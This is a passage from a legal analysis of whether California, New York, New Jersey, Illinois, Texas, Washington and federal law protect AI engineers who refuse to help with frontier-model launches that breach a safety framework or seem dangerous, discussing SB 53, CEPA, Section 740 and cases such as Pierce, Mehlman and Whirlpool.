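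Many engineers can't rely on the duty to follow a framework, because it applies only to large frontier developers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one such developer from public information, OpenAI, and it listed xAI as a smaller frontier developer. That list is now nearly a year old, and xAI has probably crossed the $500 million threshold as part of SpaceX, because the Act counts affiliates' revenue.

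An engineer at a smaller frontier developer can still use subdivision (c) if the company is about to break a duty that applies to it. The company must publish a short transparency report by the time it launches a new frontier model, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer could refuse to release a model without the report, or refuse to write such a statement. Neither duty helps an engineer whose only objection is that the company has not finished its promised tests. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, but subdivision (c) does not require a violation to carry a penalty.

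The most troubling weakness is that an engineer can read the framework carefully, still get it wrong, and lose protection for refusing. Suppose the framework promises tests on "the model" before launch. The engineer thinks this means the final version, but the company has tested a version from two weeks earlier and thinks that is enough. If a judge later agrees with the company, subdivision (c) does not protect the refusal, even if the engineer's reading was reasonable.

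Subdivision (b) would still protect the engineer for telling a manager that the launch breached the framework, if that belief was reasonable. But it would not protect the engineer for then refusing to help, and the company could try to prove that it fired the engineer only for refusing. An engineer who is unsure of the law is therefore safer reporting the breach and then helping with the launch, which is a strange thing for the law to encourage when the engineer thinks the launch is dangerous.

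### Why Case B fails

In Case B the company has kept every promise in its framework, but the engineer still thinks the launch would endanger the public. The claim under subdivision (c) fails because the engineer cannot name a law that the launch would violate. SB 53 does not forbid companies from releasing a dangerous model. According to its opening findings, safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections impose no general duty of care.

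A reasonable belief that the work is dangerous is not enough, however good the evidence. Even subdivision (b), the more generous of the two, covers only suspected violations of law. The Judicial Council of California offers an optional jury instruction that the law does not protect an employee who discloses policies they believe to be "merely unwise". The *Contreras* ruling does not change this, because Contreras had misread a real statute, while an engineer in Case B may have no statute in mind.

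The engineer's best hope is to find a commitment in the framework that turns Case B into Case A. Many safety problems come to light late, and a framework might commit the company to reassess a model when new evidence of danger appears. If the engineer has found a form of misuse that the tests missed, and the company launches without reassessing the model, it may have broken its framework. That would depend on the exact wording of the commitment.

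### The public-policy claim

California courts protected refusals before the legislature did. In *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), a union employee said that the union had told him to lie to a committee of the state legislature and fired him after he told the truth. The Court of Appeal allowed him to sue, even though he was an at-will employee, because letting employers fire people for refusing to commit perjury would undermine the law against it. The California Supreme Court built on this in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), where an employee said that the oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The court held that an employee fired in violation of fundamental public policy can sue in tort and recover tort damages.

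The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025) requires the policy behind such a claim to come from a constitution or statute, benefit the public, exist at the time of the dismissal, and be fundamental and substantial. An engineer in Case A could point to SB 53's duty to comply with a framework. The public benefit is fairly clear, since the framework deals with risks of mass death and enormous damage. A developer would probably reply that SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, and that missing one step in a company document does not violate a fundamental policy. That reply is stronger if the missed step was a formality than if it was a test for biological-weapons risk.

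Even if the engineer wins that argument, the public-policy claim may add little to subdivision (c). The engineer must show that the refusal was a "substantial motivating reason" for the dismissal, which is harder than showing that it contributed. Section 1102.6, which places a heavy burden on the employer, applies only to claims under section 1102.5. The main advantage of a public-policy claim is that it can lead to punitive damages if the employer's conduct was bad enough. Lawyers therefore have good reason to bring both claims, as Killgore's did. Sanchez treated the public-policy claim as derivative of the statutory one and revived it along with the claim under subdivision (b).

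A public-policy claim probably would not let an engineer avoid *Nejadian*'s requirement of an actual violation. In a case about reporting, the California Supreme Court held that reasonably based suspicions are enough and that an employee need not prove an actual violation. An engineer could ask a court to apply the same standard to a refusal. But the Judicial Council of California quotes a later Court of Appeal decision, *Dutra v. Mercy Medical Center*, for the rule that a public-policy claim cannot be broader than the statute on which it depends. If the engineer relies on subdivision (c), its requirement of an actual violation probably applies to the public-policy claim too. If the engineer relies directly on SB 53, the company's duty is only to comply with its framework, so a launch that complies does not violate any policy in that duty.

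For the same reason, the public-policy claim does not help the engineer in Case B. California courts require the policy to have a constitutional or statutory source, partly so that employers know in advance which dismissals are unlawful. The engineer's own judgement of the danger is not such a source. New Jersey's highest court considered a wider range of sources, including professional codes of ethics, in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a case about a doctor who objected to testing a drug.

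## Do other US states protect refusing work that is dangerous but lawful?

New York most clearly protects the engineer in Case B, who refuses a launch that breaks no rule but seems seriously dangerous. New Jersey protects the same engineer only if the launch conflicts with a recognised public policy. Illinois and Texas protect only refusals of illegal work. Washington's courts have left a little room to argue that refusing dangerous but lawful work is protected too. The New Jersey rule grew out of a dispute over a medicine for children and elderly people, in which a researcher lost after objecting on much the same grounds as the engineer in Case B.

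### Pierce and the problem of individual conscience

In 1975 Grace Pierce was a director of medical research at Ortho Pharmaceutical and the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop, but the team went ahead with the original, apparently because the marketing division told it to. Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath, and he took her off the project. She soon resigned, believing the company was demoting her, and sued.

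In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed that Ortho had in effect dismissed Pierce over the project, but still ruled against her, six to one. The court did give employees a new right to sue if an employer dismissed them contrary to "a clear mandate of public policy". The mandate could come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or, in some cases, a professional code of ethics. But the majority thought the Hippocratic oath was too general to forbid research that did not yet involve patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to approve any tests on people, so Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing. She had also called saccharin controversial, not dangerous, and her lawyer did not plan to call experts on its safety.

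More broadly, Justice Pollock wrote for the majority that "chaos would result" if one doctor could decide, by individual conscience, whether a research project should continue. Other employees and the employer might disagree in good conscience. The same concern arises at an AI company whose staff disagree about how dangerous a model is.

Justice Pashman, the only dissenter, replied that Pierce had never claimed a power to stop the project. Ortho had reassigned staff and continued without her, and she only wanted to keep her job after declining to take part. The majority had treated her refusal as if it stopped the project. Pashman was right about the facts, and his reply answers much of the conscience objection when a colleague can easily take over the task. It is less convincing when nobody else has the skill or authority to do the work.

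Pashman also doubted that the FDA was an adequate safeguard, since nobody could be sure it would learn about the safer formula. He asked whether Pierce should have waited until the first infant was in front of her, ready for a dose. The majority denied that harm had to be imminent, but it still relied on the FDA's later decision. That reasoning doesn't apply well to launching an AI model, because US law does not generally require an agency to approve one. An employer could more easily use the reasoning against an engineer who refuses to start a training run, by arguing that nobody is at risk until release. The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence against that argument, because it began in a testing environment.

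Pashman thought several codes of medical ethics could have supplied the missing mandate. The Nuremberg Code, for example, requires the scientist in charge to be prepared to end an experiment if it is likely to injure or kill a participant. AI engineering is not a licensed profession and has no code of similar force. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has a code under which members should avoid harm, but a court could easily find that code as general as the Hippocratic oath.

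### New Jersey after Pierce

New Jersey passed the Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA) in 1986. Its central section, the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Retaliatory action prohibited* (2023), protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that the employee reasonably believes is illegal, fraudulent or criminal, or "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment.

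The last of these grounds covers some lawful work. CEPA's disclosure clause omits it and, for most employees, covers only violations of law, fraud and crime. New Jersey therefore protects refusing dangerous work more broadly than reporting it, while California does the reverse. The difference is smaller in practice, because telling a manager about a danger will often count as objecting to it.

CEPA went further than Pierce by protecting reasonable beliefs, but it still required a clear mandate. The leading case on what can count as a clear mandate concerns Myron Mehlman, Mobil's director of toxicology. In September 1989 he gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary. By his account, one of them told him the company's regular petrol contained 5.7 or 5.8 percent benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. Mehlman told them to reduce it or stop selling the petrol. Mobil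 suspended him the day after he got home and dismissed him in November, saying he had used company resources to help his wife's publishing business. A jury rejected that explanation and awarded him almost $7 million, about half of it in punitive damages.

In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the award by four votes to two, although no Japanese law at the time banned petrol with that much benzene. The majority found a clear mandate mainly in a guideline from Japan's oil industry association, which set a limit of 5 percent. The guideline was voluntary, but the association's members felt bound by it, and it reflected a scientific consensus that Mobil had not disputed. It did not matter to the court that the people at risk lived in Japan.

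Mobil also argued that Mehlman should have had a specific policy in mind when he objected. The court disagreed, saying that CEPA's purpose was not "to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". An employee needs a reasonable belief that the activity is illegal, fraudulent or harmful, and there must be a substantial likelihood that it conflicts with a recognised source of public policy. The employee can identify that source later, in court. This standard is much easier to meet than California's rule for refusals, which requires an employee to prove an actual violation of a specific law.

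Mehlman objected to the sale of the petrol rather than refusing a task, but CEPA covers both in the same clause, so the ruling should also help an engineer who refuses. AI companies have voluntary standards too. If most developers adopted the same test for biological-weapons risk and treated it as binding, an engineer could compare it to the benzene limit. A single company's safety framework is a weaker basis, because the court stressed that it did not rely only on Mobil's agreement to follow the guideline.

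Mehlman could also cite a numerical limit for benzene, and a laboratory could measure whether the petrol exceeded it. AI experts have no comparable agreement about how much help with a pathogen is too much. The *Mehlman* court quoted an earlier ruling that a "vague, controversial, unsettled" policy is not a clear mandate, and the two dissenters doubted that there was a clear mandate even for benzene in 1989.

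According to a New Jersey Courts summary, the same court said in 2014 that judges should read CEPA liberally. James Hitesman, the nurse who brought that case, was worried about infections at a nursing home. He still lost, because the code of ethics he cited set standards for nurses, not for how his employer should control infections.

The outcome of Case B in New Jersey therefore depends on the kind of danger. An engineer who finds that a model gives practical help with biological weapons could cite the criminal laws against making them as evidence of a clear public policy. The company would reply that those laws punish people who make such weapons or knowingly help, not companies that release a general-purpose model that passed every promised test. The engineer's argument is reasonable but could fail. If no law, regulation or industry standard addresses the danger, the engineer will probably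 lose, as Pierce did.

An engineer who ends a training run is in a worse position than one who only objects to it. *Mehlman* describes an earlier New Jersey case about a blood-bank supervisor who destroyed blood samples, allegedly to protest how the hospital identified them. The supervisor lost because the hospital had acted in response to the destruction, not the objection. New Jersey's highest court later confirmed in *Lippman v. Ethicon* that CEPA does cover safety staff when objecting is part of their job.

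### New York's protection for refusing dangerous work

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects employees who disclose an activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe either violates a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in any such activity, policy or practice". The law does not require a clear mandate of public policy.

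In the refusal clause, "such" refers back to the activities described in the disclosure clause. Danger and illegality are alternatives there, so the refusal clause covers work that is dangerous but lawful. The disclosure clause also defines the activity by what the employee reasonably believes about it. An employer would therefore find it hard to argue that the belief standard applies only to disclosures and that a refused activity must be dangerous in fact.

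The current, broader version of Section 740 took effect on 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. The old version applied only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation endangered the public, so an engineer in Case B would have had no claim.

Today, an engineer who refuses to work on a launch has a good case under New York's Section 740 if they have found a particular form of misuse that the company's tests missed, because they can describe a specific danger. Someone who refuses because advanced AI is risky in general probably cannot. Unlike SB 53, Section 740 has no minimum number of deaths, and the Institute for Law & AI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. The engineer does not have to be right, but the company could call colleagues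 to testify that they saw the same results and thought the launch was safe. A jury would then have to decide whether the engineer's belief was reasonable.

Section 740 usually requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the company a chance to fix the problem, before taking a concern to a government body. It sets no such condition for refusing to participate. It also protects individual contractors, whom California's legislature removed from SB 53, so it could protect a freelance red-teamer who refuses to certify a model as safe. Withholding a required signature fits the words "refuses to participate" fairly well, but ending a run that colleagues want to continue does not.

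Under New York's statute, an employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury, reinstatement and lost pay. The court can add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, and can make the employee pay the employer's legal costs if the claim had no basis in law or fact. The employer has a defence if it acted on "grounds other than" the protected activity, which includes the refusal. It could point to poor performance, for example, and New York's statute, unlike California's, does not require it to prove this defence by clear and convincing evidence.

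A company might avoid a dispute by moving the engineer to another project. Section 740 forbids an employer to "penalize" someone for refusing, and a transfer on equal terms might not count as a penalty. But Pierce saw her reassignment at Ortho as a demotion even though her salary stayed the same, and an engineer moved off the most important model might feel the same way.

New York also has a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to *The new frontier* by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the act largely into line with California's law. The RAISE Act does not appear to contain employee protections of its own, and it expressly bars private lawsuits, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a site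 run by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Neither point hurts a New York engineer much, because they can sue under section 740. The RAISE Act would help by making some launches unlawful. Where it requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, as SB 53 does, an engineer in Case A who refused to help breach the framework would be protected without having to prove danger. On its face, section 740's definition of a law also includes any state's statutes, so a New York engineer could arguably cite SB 53 too.

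### Illinois protects the warning but not the refusal

Illinois has separate rules for disclosing dangers and refusing work. *Public Act 103-0867*, which took effect on 1 January 2025, allows an employee to disclose a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" to a supervisor or a government agency. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists.

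The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain refusals prohibited* protects refusing an activity only if the employee believes in good faith that taking part would violate a state or federal law, rule or regulation. It does not mention danger. The earlier wording was close to California's and covered only activity that "would result in a violation". The 2025 reform therefore protects employees who misread the law in good faith, but not those who refuse lawful work only because they think it is dangerous.

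Case B fails in Illinois as a refusal claim. Oddly, an engineer who honestly but wrongly thinks a launch is illegal can refuse to work on it, while one who correctly sees that it is lawful but deadly has no such protection. The second engineer's best hope is to warn a manager before refusing, because the employer's defence requires it to have acted "solely" on grounds other than protected activity. If the warning was part of the reason for the dismissal, that defence should fail, even if the refusal was the main reason. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the company wins if it proves that it would have dismissed the engineer even without the warning.

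The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects covered employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, but it has no clause on refusing work. The section closely follows SB 53. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the Act as the third part of what looks like a coordinated set with the laws of California and New York.

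That section is also difficult to enforce. The AI law creates no private right to sue, and its civil penalties do not cover retaliation. A dismissed employee would be better off using the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the AI law leaves intact. The general act allows reinstatement, back pay and a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee, and it also lets the Attorney General sue.

The AI law is more useful for the duties it places on developers, because breaching them is illegal and an employee can refuse to take part. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must comply with its own published framework. The refusal clause should then protect an engineer in Case A who refuses a launch in the good-faith belief that it breaches the framework, even if a judge later reads the framework differently. Until then, the engineer would need to base the refusal on another law. SB 53 might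 not qualify, because "State", when capitalized in an Illinois statute, probably means Illinois.

One duty starts a year earlier, in January 2027, and covers training as well as launches. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. An engineer in Chicago could refuse to work on a training run if the company had not filed one. But the statement mostly covers the company's ownership and contact details, so the requirement would seldom help someone whose real objection is the danger.

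### Texas and Washington

Texas has one of the narrowest rules. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), deckhand Michael Hauck said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water, which a notice on board said was illegal and the Coast Guard had confirmed. The company said it had fired him for neglecting other duties. The Texas Supreme Court allowed Hauck to take his claim to trial, but limited such claims to employees fired for the "sole reason" that they refused to perform an illegal act. The court was referring to laws that carry criminal penalties.

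Case B plainly fails that test. Case A probably fails too, since a developer that breaches its framework under SB 53 faces a civil penalty, not a criminal one. Even an engineer who refused an order to commit a crime would lose if the company had dismissed them partly for another reason. Texas law matters for AI because SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its headquarters there.

Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, protects private-sector employees mainly through the public-policy claim. Its Supreme Court has been more generous than California's courts to people who are unsure of the law. In *Ellis v. City of Seattle* (2000), a technician at a city arena objected to altering equipment connected to the fire alarm, and the court accepted a reasonable belief that the law might be violated as sufficient. An engineer in Case A who misread a framework would therefore have a better chance in Washington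 than in California, if a Washington court accepted SB 53 as a source of policy.

The nearest precedent for Case B is *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), from Washington. Kevin Gardner drove an armoured truck for a company whose rules forbade drivers to leave the vehicle. He got out to help a woman fleeing a man with a knife, and the company fired him. The court held that the dismissal violated a public policy in favour of saving human life, although no statute required him to help. An engineer could argue that refusing to launch a deadly model serves the same policy. But Gardner faced an emergency that any bystander could see, and the court kept its ruling narrow. The danger from a model is usually a matter of probability and expert judgement, so a Case B claim in Washington is arguable but weak.

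### Remote and transferred employees

When deciding which state's law applies, courts usually give most weight to where an employee normally works. An engineer who works from home in Texas for a San Francisco AI company will therefore often have only the *Sabine Pilot* rule to rely on, even if their manager and the computers are in California.

The Institute for Law & AI says that California's Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts are under California law. But courts often reject a contract's choice of law if it would defeat an important policy of the state with the stronger connection to the dispute. California's Labor Code also generally lets employees who live and work in the state void a contract term that would deprive them of the protection of California law, unless their own lawyer negotiated the term.

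New Jersey's courts apply the law of the state with the greatest interest in the issue. *Mehlman* describes the earlier case of *D'Agostino v. Johnson & Johnson*, in which an American living in Switzerland said he had lost his job for refusing to bribe a Swiss official. His direct employer was Swiss, but the New Jersey parent company had allegedly ordered both the bribe and the dismissal, and the court applied New Jersey law. A remote engineer could make the same argument if executives in New Jersey ordered the work and then the dismissal. The argument is weaker if the company only has an office there.

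The New York and Illinois statutes don't settle whether they protect employees who work in other states. New York's Section 740 lets an employee sue in the county where the retaliation occurred, where the employee lives, or where the employer has its principal place of business, but this only determines which county's court hears the case. Illinois defines an employer as one with at least one employee in the state, which covers many national companies but doesn't clearly protect their staff elsewhere. An engineer in Texas fired by a manager in Manhattan could argue that the retaliation happened in New York, but couldn't count on winning.

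New York law would probably protect an engineer who moves permanently from San Francisco to the New York office and later refuses work. A short visit would probably not be enough. If the company moves an engineer to Texas after they object to a launch, the transfer itself may be retaliation under the law of the state they left.

Some engineers, such as one who lives in New Jersey and divides the week between home and a Manhattan office, may be able to choose between New Jersey's CEPA and New York's section 740. Anyone who sues under CEPA gives up overlapping claims under other state law, and an appeal court used that rule to dismiss a separate claim in Mehlman's case. The engineer in Case B would usually do better under section 740, if a court would apply it, because it requires only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger.

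## Which existing federal laws protect refusal, and do they reach AI work?

Federal law gives most AI engineers no right to refuse work. The exceptions are mostly federal employees and engineers whose AI is part of a regulated product. Congress has protected refusal in particular industries, but no federal law protects it for AI development as such. Depending on the law, workers may refuse a task because it is illegal, endangers the public, or endangers them. In Case A, where the launch breaches the company's safety framework, an engineer would need a law that protects refusing illegal work. In Case B, where the launch is lawful but dangerous, the engineer would need a law that protects refusing work that endangers the public, and the main federal examples cover transport.

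The table covers six federal provisions and a California statute on workplace hazards.

| Law | What the employee may refuse | Belief required | Warn the employer first? | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Reorganization Act | Practices that nuclear law forbids | Unclear from the wording | Yes | Staff of nuclear licensees and their contractors, the Department of Energy and some of its contractors |
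| Consumer-product statute, 15 U.S.C. 2087 | Tasks that break product-safety law | Reasonable belief | No | Staff of manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers |
| Food-safety statute, 21 U.S.C. 399d | Tasks that break the federal food and drug act | Reasonable belief | No | Staff of food businesses |
| Federal employees, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D) | Orders to violate a law, rule or regulation | None mentioned, so probably an actual violation | No | Most civilian executive-branch staff |
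| Trucking statute, 49 U.S.C. 31105 | Operating an illegal or hazardous vehicle | An actual violation, or a reasonable fear of serious injury | Only if the reason is danger | Drivers, mechanics, freight handlers and similar staff |
| OSHA rule, 29 CFR 1977.12 | Exposure to death or serious injury at work | Good faith and reasonable | Yes, where possible | Most private-sector employees |
| California Labor Code 6311 | Work that breaks a safety rule and endangers workers | An actual violation, on its wording | No | Employees in California |

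### Illegal work in nuclear power, consumer products and food

Nuclear workers have had an express right to refuse illegal work since 1992. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates complaints under many of these laws, publishes the text in *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. The Act bars employers from punishing an employee who "refused to engage in any practice made unlawful by" the nuclear statutes, "if the employee has identified the alleged illegality to the employer", so an engineer who refuses without saying why has no protection.

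The words "made unlawful" suggest that the practice must actually be illegal, but "alleged" suggests that a reasonable belief might be enough. Before Congress added the clause, the Secretary of Labor had already protected some refusals in a 1984 decision, *Pensyl v. Catalytic*. A nuclear worker could refuse work on a reasonable, good-faith belief that conditions were unsafe, but only until managers had investigated, found the work safe and explained why. An AI company could meet a similar condition quite easily by showing the engineer its test results.

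An AI developer might be a covered employer if it supplies software to a nuclear plant, but its engineers could refuse only what nuclear law forbids. A breach of a safety framework would not count. A claim is more likely to arise at the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. Contractors run most of these laboratories for the Department of Energy, and the act covers contractors that the department indemnifies against nuclear accidents. Federal law restricts who may receive information about weapons design, so a researcher who refused to train a widely available model on that information, and told a manager why, would have a good claim.

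The consumer-product statute can protect employees who are mistaken about the law. According to OSHA's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)*, the statute protects anyone who "objected to, or refused to participate in, any activity, policy, practice, or assigned task" that they reasonably believed broke product-safety law. The test in OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* (2020) is whether a reasonable person with the same training and experience could have shared the belief. An employee who reports a violation does not have to name the provision. California's section 1102.5(c), by contrast, protects a refusal only if the employee can identify the law and is right about it.

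The same guidance gives the example of a pharmacist at a grocery store who notices that a painkiller's new packaging has no warning to keep it away from children. Her supervisor tells her not to worry. She takes the product off the shelves, and the store fires her for refusing to sell it. OSHA would protect her if she reasonably believed that the packaging broke the law, even though clearing the shelves presumably also stopped her colleagues from selling it. An engineer who withholds approval for a product could argue that this is a similar refusal.

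A consumer product is an "article" that a company makes or distributes for use at home, at school, in recreation or in similar settings. A toy with a built-in chatbot fits that definition, and a household robot would too. An engineer at a company such as Figure AI might therefore be able to use the statute if the company sells robots for the home. It is doubtful whether a chatbot on a website is an article.

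Even if the product were a toy, the engineer in Case A would need to reasonably believe that skipping the promised tests broke product-safety law, and a violation of SB 53 would not be enough. In Case B, the danger alone gives no right to refuse. But companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and an engineer who found such a defect could refuse to help hide it.

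A separate statute for the auto industry, usually called MAP-21, uses similar wording to protect employees of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships. It is probably the clearest exception for AI work in the private sector. An engineer at a self-driving car manufacturer can refuse to release driving software if they reasonably believe the release would break federal vehicle-safety law.

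The food-safety statute, which became law in January 2011, uses nearly the same words. It protects refusals to violate any part of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, including the parts on medical devices, but only if the employer is in the food business. It could therefore protect an engineer who refuses to let an untested model control pasteurisation at a dairy, but not one who refuses to release unapproved diagnostic software at a company that only makes medical devices.

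Under the nuclear, consumer-product and food laws, employees have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. These laws use the same two-step causation test as California's section 1102.6.

### Federal employees and the meaning of "law"

Federal employees can refuse an illegal order in any field, including AI. Until 2017, however, the law protected them only if the order would have broken a statute. The case of Timothy Rainey, a State Department official who oversaw a contract for a training programme in Africa, exposed this problem. Rainey said a supervisor had ordered him to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dropped. He refused because he believed this would break the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying goods and services. In October 2013 the supervisor took away his contract duties.

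The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protected employees for "refusing to obey an order that would require the individual to violate a law". During Rainey's hearing, the Supreme Court decided a separate case, *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), about a nearby clause that removes protection from disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". The Court held that "law" in that clause meant only a statute. This helped whistleblowers, because an agency could no longer remove their protection by writing a regulation against disclosure.

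The Federal Circuit ruled against Rainey on the same reading in *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016). The court pointed out that the paragraph containing the refusal clause also used the longer phrase "law, rule, or regulation", so Congress had apparently meant something narrower by "a law". The history supported this. Federal employees had traditionally been expected to "comply, then grieve", which meant following an order and challenging it afterwards. When Congress considered the 1989 act, an association of senior officials argued for keeping that principle except in life-threatening situations. The judges accepted that Rainey's policy arguments had some force, but said that only Congress could change the wording.

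Congress made this change a year later in the *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), which inserted "rule, or regulation" after "law". The Congressional Budget Office expected few extra cases and estimated that even a 20 percent increase would cost less than $500,000 a year.

The amendment did not settle whether an employee who refuses an order is protected if they are wrong about the law. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill (2017) endorsed protection for employees who reasonably believe that an order is illegal. But the refusal clause does not mention belief, while the disclosure clause covers information that an employee "reasonably believes" shows wrongdoing. If a court treated that difference as deliberate, as the Federal Circuit did with the word "law", it would protect the employee only if obeying the order would actually have broken the law.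 In an earlier decision, *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense*, an employee who had refused to answer an investigator's questions lost because he had only an "unsupported subjective belief" that the investigation was illegal.

The closest government equivalent of Case A is a scientist told to deploy a model before completing required tests. If a regulation requires the tests, the scientist can refuse. If the requirement is only in the agency's internal AI policy, the refusal is probably unprotected. Rainey had argued that the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" would leave out agency policies and court orders, and Congress then adopted that phrase.

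A federal employee in Case B has no right to refuse to deploy the model, because the order is lawful. But the same statute protects them if they disclose that the model poses a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

Coverage has also become less secure this year. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that the statute excludes jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", and that the Trump administration reads those words more broadly than earlier administrations. In June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 senior civil servants into a new category of employees who can be fired for any reason (Hsu, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*, 2026). Some of the jobs are at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments (Wagner, *Trump strips civil-service protections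 from thousands of feds*, 2026). Unions have challenged the new category in court.

Agencies must still write internal rules that forbid punishing these employees for refusing an illegal order. The *Policy Template* from OPM, the government's personnel office, repeats the current wording but gives employees 15 business days to complain and sends complaints to the agency's own lawyers instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. An official who refuses to approve an AI system would have to convince the agency that gave the order. The statute does not cover staff of the CIA and the National Security Agency.

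Engineers at private companies that sell AI to the government are not federal employees. A separate law for contractors' staff protects those who report wrongdoing, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). That analysis recommends the federal-employee statute as a model for adding protection for refusal to the bill of the same name.

### Danger to the public: the trucking statute

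A truck driver can refuse to drive if doing so would violate a federal safety rule, or if the driver has a "reasonable apprehension of serious injury to the employee or the public" because of the vehicle's condition. The second ground does not require a legal violation. It applies if a reasonable person in the driver's position would see a real danger and the driver has asked the employer to fix the problem but the employer has not done so.

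In *Koch Foods v. Secretary of Labor* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a driver who justifies a refusal by claiming that driving would have been illegal must show an actual violation. A driver who misreads the rules can therefore lose on that ground but still win by showing a reasonable fear of injury.

The statute covers only people whose work directly affects the safety of commercial vehicles, such as drivers, mechanics and freight handlers. If it also covered AI developers, the danger ground would fit Case B closely, because the engineer reasonably fears serious injury to the public and has told a manager, who will not delay the launch.

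Self-driving trucks are a possible exception. Someone who supervises them remotely for a haulage company could argue that they "operate" the vehicle and may therefore refuse to send it out with faulty software. An engineer who writes the software has a weaker argument. Courts have disagreed about how broadly to interpret "operate". Alphonse Maddin's trailer brakes froze one winter night in 2009, and his employer, TransAm Trucking, told him to wait with the trailer although the heater in his cab was broken. He unhitched the trailer and drove off to get warm, and the company fired him. In 2016 an appeals court ruled 2–1 for Maddin, holding that refusing to operate a vehicle can include refusing to use it as the employer ordered. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented, arguing that Maddin had operated the truck by driving it away.

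A similar law protects railway workers, and it also covers refusing to authorise the use of unsafe equipment. The statute for seamen is broader and lets them refuse duties they reasonably expect would seriously injure themselves, other seamen or the public. If "engineer" replaced "seaman" in that statute, it would cover much of Case B.

Courts can apply such a rule more easily to transport than to AI. A mechanic can inspect the brakes after a driver refuses to use a truck, but engineers have no agreed test of whether a model is safe. An AI employer could also lose more from a single refusal, because a driver usually delays one load, while an engineer whose approval is required could delay a product with millions of users.

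### Danger to the worker: *Whirlpool* and California's statute

The OSHA rule covers far more employees than the industry-specific laws, but a much narrower range of dangers. The Labor Department wrote it as an interpretation of the 1970 workplace-safety act, which does not mention refusal. Whirlpool, the appliance manufacturer, challenged the rule after a dispute at its factory in Marion, Ohio. In June 1974 a maintenance worker there fell to his death through a wire screen that hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch falling parts. Twelve days later, two colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, refused to go out on the screen. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company gave them written reprimands.

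In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a rule that lets an employee refuse work in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, there is too little time to get help from OSHA, and there is no reasonable alternative. Where possible, the employee must first ask the employer to correct the danger.

The court stressed that the rule gives employees no power to make the employer fix the hazard or to clear other people from the workplace. The rule therefore protects employees who refuse work, but doesn't let them halt it. Employees can also lose their protection if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably. They have only 30 days to complain to OSHA, and they cannot sue under the federal act themselves if the Labor Department decides not to.

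California's section 6311 has no urgency requirement, but it protects employees only if the work they refuse would violate a workplace-safety law, standard or order, and the violation would create "a real and apparent hazard to the employee or his or her fellow employees". The employee doesn't always need to point to a detailed rule, because a breach of the employer's general duty to provide a safe workplace also counts as a violation. Someone dismissed in breach of section 6311 can sue for lost wages.

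Neither law helps the engineer in Case A or Case B, because starting a training run or approving a launch does not endanger the people in the office. The engineer would probably not succeed by arguing that a pandemic or a large cyberattack would also harm the company's staff, because the OSHA rule requires a hazardous condition at the workplace and section 6311 requires a violation of workplace-safety law.

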